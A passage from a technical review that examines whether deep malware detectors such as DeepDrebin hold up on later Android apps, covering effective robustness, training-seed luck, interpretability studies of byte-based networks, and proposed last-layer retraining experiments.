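A model might do better on later data simply because it does better on current data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong support for this idea. They trained many image classifiers and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data that differed from the training set, such as satellite images from later years. On suitably rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line for many of these changes in the data, across different designs, training times and amounts of training data.

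If such a line exists, a model's later performance is only surprising when it lies off the line. The distance from it is called effective robustness:

$$\rho = a_{\text{later}} - \beta(a_{\text{start}})$$

Here $a_{\text{start}}$ and $a_{\text{later}}$ are the model's accuracies before and after the shift, and $\beta$ is the later accuracy that the line predicts from the starting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many detectors follow the rule $\beta(a) = 1.5a - 0.75$. A detector that starts at 0.90 should then end at 0.60, and one that starts at 0.94 should end at 0.66. The second loses 28 points instead of 30, but both have an effective robustness of zero, so a smaller loss over time can result simply from a higher starting accuracy. If the second detector ended at 0.70 instead, its effective robustness would be 0.04.

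A better starting score doesn't explain the original comparison, because the network didn't have one. In the extended study, Drebin was ahead by only 0.01 in cross-validation. The network then led for a year before falling far behind in early 2017, whereas starting scores alone would have given Drebin a tiny lead throughout.

The idea is more plausible for *LAMDA*, where the network started 2 points ahead of the SVM and finished almost 6 ahead. But in the same benchmark, the network with 925 features started slightly lower than the one with 4,561 and finished higher. Someone choosing between them by their scores on current data would pick the one that does worse in later years.

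Similar exceptions exist elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship on images of tumour tissue from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that some models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that the linear relationship can fail for tabular data when $P(y \mid x)$ changes. There's no obvious reason why learning the old rule better should help in that case.

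Two models are too few to show how later performance depends on starting performance. One would need dozens of detectors, deep and shallow, trained on the same apps with different settings and amounts of data. Instead of comparing F1, one could plot how much malware each detector caught in 2016 against how much it caught in 2014, at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the networks lay above the line that the shallow models followed, their starting scores couldn't explain that advantage.

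### Luck

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe differences between models that arise by chance and that ordinary tests don't reveal. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but differed much more on images with certain distortions, such as heavy pixelation.

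This could happen with malware. Suppose that all the malware in one family from 2014 requests a certain permission and also contains a screen with a certain name. A network trained on the 2014 data could identify the family equally well by either feature. If the developers rename the screen in 2016, a network that relies on the screen name will fail, while one that relies on the permission will still work. Cross-validation on the 2014 apps would give both networks the same score.

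This affects the standard linear SVM much less. Its penalty on large weights gives each dataset a single best set of weights and divides the weight equally between two features that always occur together. Comparing one trained network with one SVM therefore means comparing a random draw with a nearly fixed value.

The variation in DeepDrebin's AUT between seeds is unknown. Where the extended study gives two figures for the same version of the network, tuned or untuned, they differ by 0.01 or 0.02. This difference is small compared with the original gap of 0.06, but not with the later gap of 0.03.

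Random seeds, however, do not explain well why Drebin led for the first few months and the network led later. Both studies found this pattern, even though the network's weights and training settings were different. The pattern probably comes from the two kinds of model and these particular apps. Training 20 networks with different seeds would settle the matter with little compute. If their AUTs had a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of their average would be only about 0.007.

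The choice of test apps is another source of luck. If the two models disagree about $n$ malicious apps, and the apps are independent, the difference in the number they catch has a standard error of at most about $\sqrt{n}$. The 2019 test set has about 7,000 malicious apps, so the standard error is at most about 84. The network caught 560 more malicious apps than Drebin, which is more than six times that limit.

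AUT is more fragile than this total because it weights months equally. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* lists 81, 23 and 8 malicious apps for the last three months of 2016. These apps are less than 2% of the test malware, but their months carry 11% of the weight in the 24-month AUT. If one model's F1 were 0.2 higher in only those months, its AUT would rise by 0.02. Those months probably didn't decide the comparison, since the models were level in that quarter in the extended study.

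Malicious apps aren't independent, though, because many are variants of the same program. A model that recognises one variant will often recognise hundreds. The 560 extra detections could therefore come from dozens of families or from two or three large ones that happened to suit the network. Counting the extra detections by family would show which. Averaging over more seeds wouldn't, and neither would drawing more apps from the same years, because the same large families would still dominate.

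## What do the hidden layers of malware classifiers represent?

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of DeepDrebin's two hidden layers, although Pendlebury and colleagues' explanation for its lead depends on what those layers learned. Researchers have analyzed a few other malware classifiers, mostly networks that read Windows programs byte by byte. Their results give some idea of what such networks can learn, but many of their methods explain why a program was classified as it was, not what a hidden layer represents.

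### Ways to read a hidden layer

Each unit in a hidden layer outputs a number with no label. The simplest way to find out what the number means is to run many files through the network and look for what the files with the highest values share. If a unit's hundred strongest inputs all contain the names of encryption functions, the unit probably detects those names. But it may also give moderate values for thousands of unrelated files, and the next layer receives those values too. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls this polysemanticity, meaning that single units respond in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units.

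A strong response also doesn't show that a unit affects the verdict. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a way to estimate that. It takes the score for one file and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the input. The total stays the same at every layer. In one simple version, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

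where $h_i$ is the unit's value, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ the share that unit $j$ already has. If unit $j$ has a share of 0.6 and two inputs that add 3 and 1 to its sum, the inputs get 0.45 and 0.15. If they add 3 and −1, they get 0.9 and −0.3. The result applies to a single file, and other rules for dividing the shares give other answers.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property the researcher chooses, such as whether an app sends text messages, from the numbers in a hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, counts probes among the most widely used tools. An accurate probe shows that the layer holds the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for suspicious calls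 and one for file size, and the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe would recover the file size perfectly, although it has no effect on the classification. Probes also need a control, such as an untrained network of the same shape, because even random weights preserve much of the information in the input.

Probing for the label is not very informative. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, found that classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. The paper attributes this to the last layer, which is a linear classifier and so needs classes that a linear rule can separate. So if malware and benign apps were easier to tell apart in DeepDrebin's second hidden layer than in its first, that would be poor evidence that the second layer's features last longer.

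Sparse autoencoders don't require choosing a property in advance. They are small extra networks that rewrite a hidden layer's output $x$ as a longer list $z$, in which only a few numbers differ from zero for any one input, and then rebuild $x$ from that list. With $\hat{x}$ as the rebuilt version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the numbers in $z$ to zero. A layer of 200 units might become a list of 2,000 numbers, ideally with one meaning each. This is a response to polysemanticity, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives as a reason why probes on the raw units can mislead. Someone still has to work out what the new numbers mean, though, and some of them may be artefacts of the method.

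None of these methods proves that a unit causes a verdict. Proving that requires changing the unit's value, leaving the rest of the network alone, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Attribution to the input

Most explanations of malware classifiers skip the hidden layers and assign responsibility to the input. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, use a method called integrated gradients. It compares an input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$ and adds up the slope of the network's score $f$ along the straight line between them:

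$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With an all-zero baseline, the result for Drebin is the weights of the features an app has. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out that Drebin's built-in explanations use the same values.

Integrated gradients are designed to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same score for every input, however different their hidden layers are. This is sensible for explaining verdicts, but it means the attributions alone can't show what a hidden layer represents.

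### A network that reads raw bytes

The most detailed study is *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, by Coull and Gardner (2019) of the security company FireEye. It analyses a network that reads the first 100 KB of a Windows program. The file begins with headers, which tell the operating system how to load it, followed by sections of code and data. The network receives only the bytes in order, with no information about this format.

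The classifier's first stage, the embedding, replaces each byte with a learned list of 10 numbers. Five convolutional layers then slide small pattern detectors, called filters, along their input. These layers alternate with pooling layers, which condense the results. A final layer turns the output into a score.

Coull and Gardner trained three versions. The third uses dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them.

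| Version | Training files | Period | Malware | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | Jul–Nov 2016 | 50% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | Jul 2015–Jul 2017 | 20% | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | Jul 2015–Jul 2017 | 20% | 0.869 | 0.87 |

The scores come from 16.55 million files that appeared between June and August 2018. Half of these were malware, so a detector that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.67. The scores are therefore higher than they would be if malware made up about a tenth of the files, as it did in the Android tests.

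Coull and Gardner studied the networks using 4,000 files from the baseline's training data, half of them malware, and six files from the ransomware families NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit. They examined the embedding, the first convolutional layer, and the contribution of each input byte to the final score.

### The byte embedding

Training moves bytes close together in the embedding if later layers treat them alike. A byte far from all the others probably has a distinct role. Coull and Gardner clustered the embeddings of the 256 possible bytes and the padding symbol, and counted those that fitted into no cluster. There were 13 in the small version, 31 in the baseline and 158 in the dropout version. In the small and baseline versions, one large cluster held most of the bytes, so those bytes were largely interchangeable to the network.

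The small and baseline versions isolate several of the same bytes. Coull and Gardner interpret the values 0 to 3 as codes for processor registers, 232 as the instruction that calls a function, and three others as the letters e, o and t. The baseline also isolates a few more characters and two loop instructions.

These interpretations are plausible, but a byte's meaning depends on its context in the program. A zero byte can stand for a register or fill empty space, and the byte for "e" represents a letter only when it appears in text. The embedding handles each byte separately, so only later layers can distinguish these uses.

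### First-layer filters

The first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each of which covers 11 bytes at a time and produces a value at 102,390 positions in the file. Coull and Gardner collected the 100 highest values from each of the 4,000 files. For the ransomware, they also decoded the bytes at those positions into text and processor instructions.

Most of the filters described respond either to the names of functions that a program imports from Windows or to short runs of instructions.

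| Version | Example of a text filter | Example of an instruction filter |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Certain letters, as in "CryptEncrypt" and "CryptDecrypt" | Any run of "push" instructions |
| Baseline | "r" and "s", as in "GetProcAddress" | "push" instructions followed by a "call" |
| Baseline with dropout | The word "Directory" | A particular run of "mov" instructions |

Programs often use "push" to pass values to a function and "call" to run it, so the baseline's instruction filter picks out function calls that take several values. Together, the two kinds of filter cover much of what an analyst would want to know about a program's use of Windows functions. But Coull and Gardner point out that the network can't connect a function's name to the place where the program calls it, because the link is an address the network can't follow.

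The filters become narrower from the first row to the last. In the small version, a filter that responds to a few letters also responds to many similar names. The dropout version has a filter for a single word, and its most active filter responds only to a kind of padding between sections. The looser filters would probably cope better if malware authors replaced one encryption function with another of a similar name, but Coull and Gardner didn't test this. The looser filters also respond to more irrelevant text.

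The strongest responses to malware are concentrated in the headers at the start of the file in the small version, but spread through the file in the dropout version. For benign files, the distribution differs much less between the two versions.

In the small and baseline versions, malware accounts for far more of the strong responses than benign files do, while with dropout the split is 55% to 45%. Coull and Gardner take this as a sign that dropout made the filters less specific to malware. But if every file supplied its 100 highest values and half the files were malware, malware and benign files should have equal totals in all three versions. Coull and Gardner don't explain why they don't.

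### From bytes to the verdict

For the end-to-end analysis, Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, a method related to integrated gradients that averages over many baselines taken from real files. They joined neighbouring bytes that pushed the score in the same direction into stretches, then looked up what the most influential stretches contained.

In the program that spread WannaCry, the small and baseline versions of the classifier counted a checksum of zero as evidence of malware. The checksum is a header value used to detect damaged files, and it is often wrong in malware. Other influential features were a missing entry for a security certificate, the import and export tables of a second program hidden inside the first, and several import names. Experts have designed features much like these for traditional classifiers.

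Some of the strongest evidence that a file was benign came from the Rich header, a block of data that only Microsoft's linker (a tool for assembling programs) adds. This puzzled Coull and Gardner at first, because the block's contents are encrypted and look random, so the network shouldn't be able to learn much from them. They suggest that the network detects whether the block is present from the position of a piece of text that comes right after it. The block's presence is a useful clue because a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi. A network might work this out without help, but the explanation is still a guess. Removing the block from some files, or moving the text, would have tested it.

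Instruction sequences are common among the first-layer filters but absent from the end-to-end features. Coull and Gardner conclude that the network's depth allowed it to combine simple patterns into more meaningful ones. That may be right, but the combining would have to happen in convolutional layers two to five, which they didn't examine. GradientSHAP shows that the checksum bytes influenced the score, but it doesn't identify which units were involved.

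The names of the features can also suggest more than the network has learned. The paper lists "incorrect checksums" among the learned features, but the example is a checksum of zero. Verifying a checksum requires adding up the whole file, and this network reads only the first 100 KB. It has probably learned to detect a blank field, which is a much simpler pattern.

The findings also depend on the choice of examples. Coull and Gardner named the most influential stretches in a handful of ransomware files, and they could name only what they recognised. A useful pattern that no expert had thought of might have looked like noise to them, as the Rich header nearly did.

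### More generic features, worse detection

Coull and Gardner call it paradoxical that the version with the least training data scored highest. However, the small and baseline versions also differ in the period their files come from, the share of malware, and whether the researchers balanced the malware families. The small version's training data had the same share of malware as the test data. The baseline's training data was 20% malware, which should make it flag fewer files at the same threshold and so lower its F1. This difference makes the gap in F1 hard to interpret, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline's ROC-AUC was also slightly lower.

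The effect of dropout is clearer because nothing else changed. It lowered F1 by 0.05 and ROC-AUC by 0.09. It also changed the role of the checksum feature: a zero had been evidence of malware, but with dropout, any other value was evidence that the file was benign.

Coull and Gardner favour the explanation that a detector benefits from a bias towards signs of malware. If such signs are reliable, their absence is also good evidence that a file is benign, much as with a traditional antivirus signature. The dropout version may instead have needed more training, since dropout can double or triple the time a network takes to learn. They consider this less likely because that version's error on the validation data had stopped falling. They report only one run of each version.

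The dropout version's features were "more generic" in the sense that they applied more evenly to malware and benign files, but its individual filters were narrower. Slides about the study from FireEye (2019) describe the features as "more specific" and equally applicable to both classes.

This matters for the explanation of DeepDrebin's lead, which assumes that a network does better on later apps when its features are more general. Here the dropout version, whose features applied most evenly to the two classes, had the worst detection on files from about a year after the training data ended. There was only one test period, so the dropout version may have been worse from the start.

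### MalConv and the file header

MalConv is a better-known network that also reads raw bytes, but it has only one convolutional stage. After that stage, it keeps only the highest value of each filter across the whole file. Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version that reads the first megabyte. They chose an empty file, which contains only padding, as the baseline because MalConv gave a file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware.

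In the malware that Demetrio and colleagues examined, the headers influenced MalConv's verdict more than any other part of the file. Some of that influence came from the DOS header, which is left over from an older operating system and almost entirely ignored by Windows. The paper also describes the main code section as having "a large impact", so its summary, which states that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, is stronger than the results support. Altering header bytes could change the verdict, which shows that the headers do affect MalConv's decisions, but the experiment doesn't show which filters are responsible.

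Both networks depended heavily on the part of the file in and between the headers, which contains the checksum, the certificate entry and the Rich header. The studies disagree mainly about whether what the networks learned there is meaningful. Coull and Gardner present their results as a stark contrast to the earlier ones, with influential features throughout the file, many of which have clear meanings. The FireEye slides describe the results only as "partly" contradicting the earlier ones.

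Some of the remaining contrast may come from the baselines. Most of the DOS header is the same in every Windows program. Those bytes can receive attribution when the baseline is an empty file, but not when it is another real program, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero. GradientSHAP could therefore give them almost no influence even in a network that used them exactly as MalConv does.

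The networks also had different training data and read different amounts of each file. The slides list depth, the dataset and step-by-step pooling as the apparent reasons for the better features, but this comparison can't separate their effects. To do that, one would have to train both designs on the same files and analyse them with the same method and baseline.

### One hidden node in an n-gram network

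Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, come closer to interpreting a hidden layer like DeepDrebin's. Their network has a single hidden layer of 40 nodes. Its inputs are yes-or-no features, as in Drebin, but each one records whether a file contains a particular six-byte sequence. They started with more than 2.5 billion sequences and kept 9,980. The task was to sort 10,896 malicious files into nine families, so the network never had to tell malware from benign programs.

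They chose the test file that the network had most confidently assigned to a family called Kelihos_ver3. Relevance propagation gave one of the 40 nodes by far the largest share of responsibility for this result, 0.61. They then treated that node as if it were the network's output and traced its value back to the input.

No byte sequence stood out. The ten most relevant had shares between 0.026 and 0.034, so the node seems to add up a lot of weak evidence. The last three bytes of the top sequence spell "Get", which begins the names of many Windows functions, but most of the others are zeros and small numbers with no obvious meaning. Briguglio and Saad don't suggest a meaning for the node as a whole.

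The node's value was −0.99997, close to −1, the lower limit of the tanh function that produces it. Because the network has no constant terms, the weighted sum behind this value must be about −5.5. If half of that sum disappeared, the node's value would still be below −0.99, and the input to the next layer would barely change. This is one way a hidden node could keep a verdict stable when malware loses some of its familiar features. It doesn't carry over directly to DeepDrebin, whose ReLU units have no upper limit and pass on every change while they are active. The value also comes from the easiest file for the network, so an extreme value is to be expected.

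Briguglio and Saad also removed the four byte sequences with the highest average relevance for this family from the files that the network had classified correctly, and the network made no new mistakes. When they removed the nine features with the largest weights from a linear model, it made 24 more mistakes across all the files. The two tests differ in the number of features removed and the files used, so they are not a fair test of whether the network relies less on a few features than the linear model does. Before any features were removed, the linear model was slightly more accurate, at 96.2% against the network's 94.2%, though the two figures come from different kinds of test split.

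### Detectors that treat programs as images

Another approach turns the bytes of a program into the pixels of a greyscale picture and uses networks designed for photographs. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, rebuilt six such networks that sort malware into families. They analysed the last convolutional layer of each, mostly with a method called HiResCAM. If $A^f$ is the map of values that filter $f$ produces and $s$ is the score for a family, the result is

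$$\sum_f \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f} \odot A^f$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two maps position by position. A region stands out if the filters respond strongly there and the score is sensitive to their responses. The map is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 2% of the picture. Because it adds all the filters together, it shows where in the file the evidence lies, but not what any single filter detects.

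Brosolo and colleagues averaged the maps for each family. For the AntiFW family, two of the networks relied mainly on the top of the picture, while a third, which was at least as accurate overall, relied on a different area. Networks can therefore give the same classification using different parts of a file, which looks like a case of underspecification.

The maps sometimes highlighted recognisable parts of a file. For the Elkern family, they highlighted the header and a section containing text typical of Delphi programs. For Expiro, they highlighted a repeated byte pattern near the end of a compressed section. For a family that floods online malware scanners with files, they highlighted an area between two sections, which Brosolo and colleagues couldn't explain.

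As a kind of causal test, they also combined the maps of two networks, blacked out the regions that neither used much, and trained a different model, a vision transformer, on the masked images. With the best masks, its F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on one dataset, from 0.93 to 0.95 on another and from 0.87 to 0.89 on the third.

This suggests that the maps find useful regions, but the gain could have another cause. The masks come from networks that were already better at the task, and their shapes differ between families, so the transformer might have learned to recognise a family partly from the pattern of black areas. A control that kept the mask shapes but scrambled the contents of the pictures would show how much the shapes alone reveal. Even without this problem, the experiment tests regions of the input on a different model from the ones that produced the maps, and it doesn't change anything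 in a hidden layer.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are now standard tools for studying language models, but researchers have hardly used them on malware classifiers. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026), which reconstructs family trees of malware from latent representations, is one of the few recent papers to use a probe. The last hidden layer of one of its networks represents an image of a program's memory as 2,048 numbers. A linear probe on these numbers predicted the correct family, out of 538, for 94.9% of samples.

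The probe reveals little about the layer, because Amalan and colleagues had already trained the network to name families, which it did with about 95% accuracy. The probe nearly copies the network's own last step. They used it to check that the numbers were suitable for building trees, which is reasonable. Probing for something the network had not learned to predict, such as whether a program encrypts files, would better test what else the layer represents.

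No published work appears to apply a sparse autoencoder to a malware classifier. The nearest examples are in other fields. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for language models that sort texts by topic. For each feature the autoencoder finds, the tool shows the texts that activate the feature, how the predicted probabilities vary with its strength, and which mistakes the classifier makes on those texts. In a news classifier, one feature responded to sports statistics. The same display for malware could show an analyst whether a feature responds to one family or to a type of behaviour that many families share. *LPASS* (2025) applies linear probes to language models that detect vulnerabilities in code, a related security task.

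Some researchers avoid the problem by designing networks that are easier to interpret. For example, *I-MAD* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that calculates a separate weight for each feature of each file, so its final step works like a linear model.

### The middle layers, and DeepDrebin

Most of this evidence comes from the two ends of a network. Coull and Gardner examined the first convolutional layer, while Brosolo et al. and Amalan et al. worked with layers near the output. Briguglio and Saad's network has no middle layers. One exception, a study described in the survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), calculated the importance of units in a network's internal layers, but to detect manipulated inputs rather than to find out what the layers represent. If deep networks build lasting features out of short-lived ones, much of this probably happens in the middle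 layers, which very few studies have examined.

Researchers have also studied only a few designs, most of them old. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a shift towards transformers, most of which take instructions, graphs or other prepared features instead of raw bytes. Transformers can relate distant parts of a file to each other directly, and may have no equivalent of filters that respond to 11 neighbouring bytes.

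DeepDrebin's input features have no meaningful order, so it can't learn anything like the position of a header. Published explanations of Android detectors that use Drebin's features appear to cover only the input features, not the hidden layers.

The network is small, so its hidden layers should be fairly easy to study. Each of the 200 units in the first layer has one weight per feature, so anyone with the trained network could list the strings that affect a unit most, as with Drebin. The second layer is harder because each of its units combines up to 200 units from the first. But the network has only 400 hidden units, so a researcher could set each one to zero in turn and count how many classifications change.

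## Do the features in the hidden layers stay useful as the data age?

Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that DeepDrebin outperformed Drebin for a while because its hidden layers had learned features that stay useful longer than permissions and API calls. In the strong sense, this means that the weights the last layer learned in 2014 still work on the hidden features years later. In the weak sense, it means that the hidden features still carry information about malware, but the last layer needs new weights to use it.

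Suppose one hidden unit responds to apps that secretly send text messages. If legitimate payment apps later start to activate it too, the unit still carries information, but the last layer gives it too much weight. Retraining that layer on a few new labels could correct this. If malware instead starts sending messages through calls that the unit doesn't respond to, the unit stays at zero, and changing its weight in the last layer won't help.

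DeepDrebin's F1 fell from about 0.7 in early 2015 to below 0.3 in early 2017, so its features did not last for long in the strong sense. They may still have lasted in the weak sense. The explanation leads to three predictions:

1. A linear classifier trained on the hidden-layer outputs of old apps should lose less over time than one trained on the raw features of the same apps.
2. Once the network has decayed, retraining only its last layer on recent labels should restore most of what it lost.
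3. Malware and benign apps should stay separate for longer in the hidden layers than in the raw features.

The comparison between DeepDrebin and Drebin comes close to testing the prediction about linear classifiers, because DeepDrebin's last layer is a linear classifier that takes the outputs of 200 hidden units. But the two models differ in how they were trained and where their thresholds lie. Training the same kind of SVM on both sets of features would remove those differences.

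### An experiment on DeepDrebin

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on DeepDrebin, although it would need little computing power. A researcher could train the network on apps from 2014, freeze it, and record the outputs of both hidden layers for those apps and all later ones. The next step would be to train one SVM on each layer's 2014 outputs and a third on the raw 2014 features. Testing the three SVMs on the later apps would show which features stay useful longest without new labels. For each later quarter, the researcher could then retrain different parts of the network on the quarter's first apps and test on the rest.

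| Part retrained on recent apps | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | The hidden features and the old last layer both still work |
| Last layer | The hidden features are still useful, but the old last layer is out of date |
| First hidden layer | The strings have changed, but the later layers still combine them well |
| Whole network | The raw features still hold enough information |
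| Separate linear model on raw features | Recovery doesn't require hidden layers |

The share of the loss that the last layer can restore is

$$R = \frac{F_{\text{last}} - F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{old}}}$$

where $F_{\text{old}}$ is the F1 of the old network, $F_{\text{last}}$ its F1 with a new last layer, and $F_{\text{all}}$ its F1 after full retraining. If these are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.80, the new last layer restores 0.30 of the 0.35 points, or 86%.

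A high $R$ would not be enough to show that the hidden features stay useful, because a linear model on the raw features also improves with new labels. The hidden features have to beat that model with the same number of labels. Even then, they have an unfair advantage when labels are scarce, because 200 weights are easier to fit than 10,000. Comparing them with the features of an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of the benefit comes only from having fewer features. The experiment would also need several training years, many random seeds and the same false-alarm rate for every model.

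The malware detector in *Fast & Furious* (2022) makes a similar choice in operation. Depending on the level of drift, it either updates only the classifier or also retrains the stage that turns programs into features. That stage comes before the classifier and isn't one of its hidden layers, so the design doesn't test the explanation for DeepDrebin.

### What happens to hidden features over time

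Kamol and colleagues plotted how the outputs of a malware detector's last hidden layer change over the years. They trained a network on apps from 2013, recorded the layer's 128 outputs for apps from each later year, and reduced them to two dimensions. They fitted the reduction on the 2013 data alone, so the plots for different years are comparable. With static features, malware and benign apps are fairly separate in 2013 and 2014. The two classes mix from 2016 onwards, most of all in 2017 and 2018, when malware appears in areas that benign apps used to occupy.

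The hidden features clearly age, but there are no matching plots of the raw features to show which age faster. A two-dimensional plot of 128 numbers can also hide a separation that a linear classifier would find. In the main tests, the network's average ROC-AUC with static features stayed well above 50 in later years. The network calculates its scores from its last hidden layer by a linear rule, so the classes had not merged completely in that layer.

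The hospital study by Guo and colleagues comes closest to comparing linear classifiers on hidden and raw features over time. On tasks where performance declined, ROC-AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with features from a frozen transformer, compared with 7% with simple counts. But the transformer had pretraining, data from extra patients and broader medical categories, none of which DeepDrebin's hidden layers had.

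Researchers can also make features last without a network. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) studies a hospital database where a new record system renamed the measurements. With raw features, the ROC-AUC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. Grouping the features by clinical meaning reduced the drop to 0.06. A malware researcher could similarly group API calls that do the same job and use the groups as features in a linear SVM.

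### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known evidence for last-layer retraining comes from images and text and doesn't concern time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that rely on misleading clues. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can score well by using the background, but it then fails on the few birds shown against the other background.

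Kirichenko and colleagues trained each network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on separate data. These data contained equal numbers of examples from each group, such as landbirds on water. The table gives worst-group and average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
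| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The hidden layers had evidently learned useful features that the old last layer underused. A malware detector could likewise represent a lasting sign of malware but give more weight to a web address that predicted malware better in 2014.

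The comparison is limited, though, because the groups stay the same and only their proportions change, whereas later malware includes families that no 2014 app belongs to. The four networks had also been pretrained on large collections of images or text. In further tests, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves, where the top half was a simple but misleading clue. A new last layer could recover the information in the bottom half almost perfectly when the clue was wrong in just 1% of the training pictures, but not when the clue was always right and the bottom half was hard to recognise. A malware detector may likewise need some training apps that show the lasting feature without the temporary one.

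Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the new last layer should be trained on data the network hasn't seen. Rubachev and colleagues reused training rows, which may be one reason the same step didn't help on business tables.

### Retraining a different layer

Retraining the last layer works best for only some kinds of change in the data. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained different parts of image networks on a small amount of labelled new data. Retraining the first block of layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for new kinds of object within known classes, and the last layer for a changed link between features and labels.

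Only one of these changes involved time. In a set of satellite images, the network had to recognise types of buildings and land use in later years and different regions. The table compares the results with those for tissue images from different hospitals. Both tests used a pretrained vision transformer, and the figures are percentage accuracies on the new data.

| Layers retrained | Tissue images | Satellite images |
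|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| Embedding, before the first block | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 |
| All layers | 92.3 | 38.9 |

On the satellite images, a new last layer gained only 1.4 points, compared with 9.4 for the last three blocks. This suggests that some of the hidden features had become less suitable. But the last-layer result varied a lot across the three runs (standard deviation 5.5 points), and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of time from that of region.

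Lee and colleagues also mathematically analysed a network with two layers of weights. They showed that when new data contain "directions" absent from the training data, the network can learn them from very few examples if only the first layer is retrained. Retraining both layers can do worse, because the last layer changes too and the network loses part of what it had learned.

A string that no training app contains is a new direction in this sense. If malware authors replace old strings with new ones that do the same job, DeepDrebin's first layer will be out of date, but its second may still combine behaviours correctly. Retraining only the last layer would then fail even though part of the network was still useful. The experiment on DeepDrebin should therefore also retrain the first layer separately.

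### Why deeper isn't always more lasting

Experiments on images show that layers near the end of a network can build less general features than the layers before them, so the deepest features may not stay useful the longest.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached linear probes to every layer of several image classifiers. In a plain 13-layer network, the probe on the fourth layer already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the probe on the seventh layer reached that level. The remaining layers, which Masarczyk and colleagues call "the tunnel", add little accuracy but compress the representation until it varies in only about as many independent ways as there are classes.

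They then tested the layers of these networks on ten kinds of object that had not been in the training data, by training new linear classifiers on labelled pictures of those objects. In most cases the best layer was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell in later layers. Compression discards differences that the training labels don't require. If a network only has to recognise cats, it can ignore the difference between a tabby and a Siamese, but that difference matters if someone later wants to tell them apart.

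A detector that only has to separate malware from benign apps could similarly stop distinguishing malware that extorts money from malware that secretly sends text messages. This might do no harm until a new family appears that resembles one but not the other. DeepDrebin may be too shallow for this effect, because it has only two hidden layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues varied the depth of plain networks, the tunnel always began at about the fourth layer. But tunnels were longer when there were fewer classes, and malware detection has only two. Their test also used new classes rather than older and newer examples of the same classes.

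Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze publicly available networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They used nine datasets in which the classes stayed the same but the images varied, with changes such as added noise, different artistic styles or different proportions of groups. None of these changes came from the passage of time.

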